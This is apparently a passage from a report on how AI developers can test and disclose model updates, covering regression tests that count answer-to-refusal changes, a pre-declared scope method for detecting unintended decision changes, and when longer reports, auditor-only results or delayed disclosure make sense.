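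Fixed regression tests are the best starting point. *RADE* suggests measuring the share of test requests for which the type of outcome changes, for example from an answer to a refusal. Suppose that, out of 10,000 requests, the updated model refuses 120 that the old one answered and answers 80 that the old one refused. The share is 2%, and the developer has 200 changes to inspect, some of which may be improvements. This measure doesn't detect answers that get worse without becoming refusals, so the developer also has to score the quality of the answers.

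Usama and Qadir propose a more demanding version. Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update should affect and publishes a hash of that declaration. After training, the developer runs the old and new models on the same real traffic and counts the decisions that changed outside the declared area. In their experiments, a few hundred to a few thousand samples were enough to show that at most 5% of those decisions had changed, provided the update was trained to preserve them. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it failed for every update they tried on open-ended chat. It looks more promising for safety classifiers and routers, which make simple choices.

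Brief notes work well for minor changes only if the developer doesn't rely on its own expectations to decide which changes are minor. OpenAI, for example, expected the April 2025 update to be subtle. It would be safer to run the fixed tests first and publish a longer report whenever a score moves by more than a set margin. This approach also follows DORA's advice against treating every change alike.

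Auditor-only results and delays make sense as exceptions. An auditor could run the secret prompts and publish just the scores. A developer could hold back a result that would help people exploit an unfixed weakness, but it should announce the delay and set a deadline.
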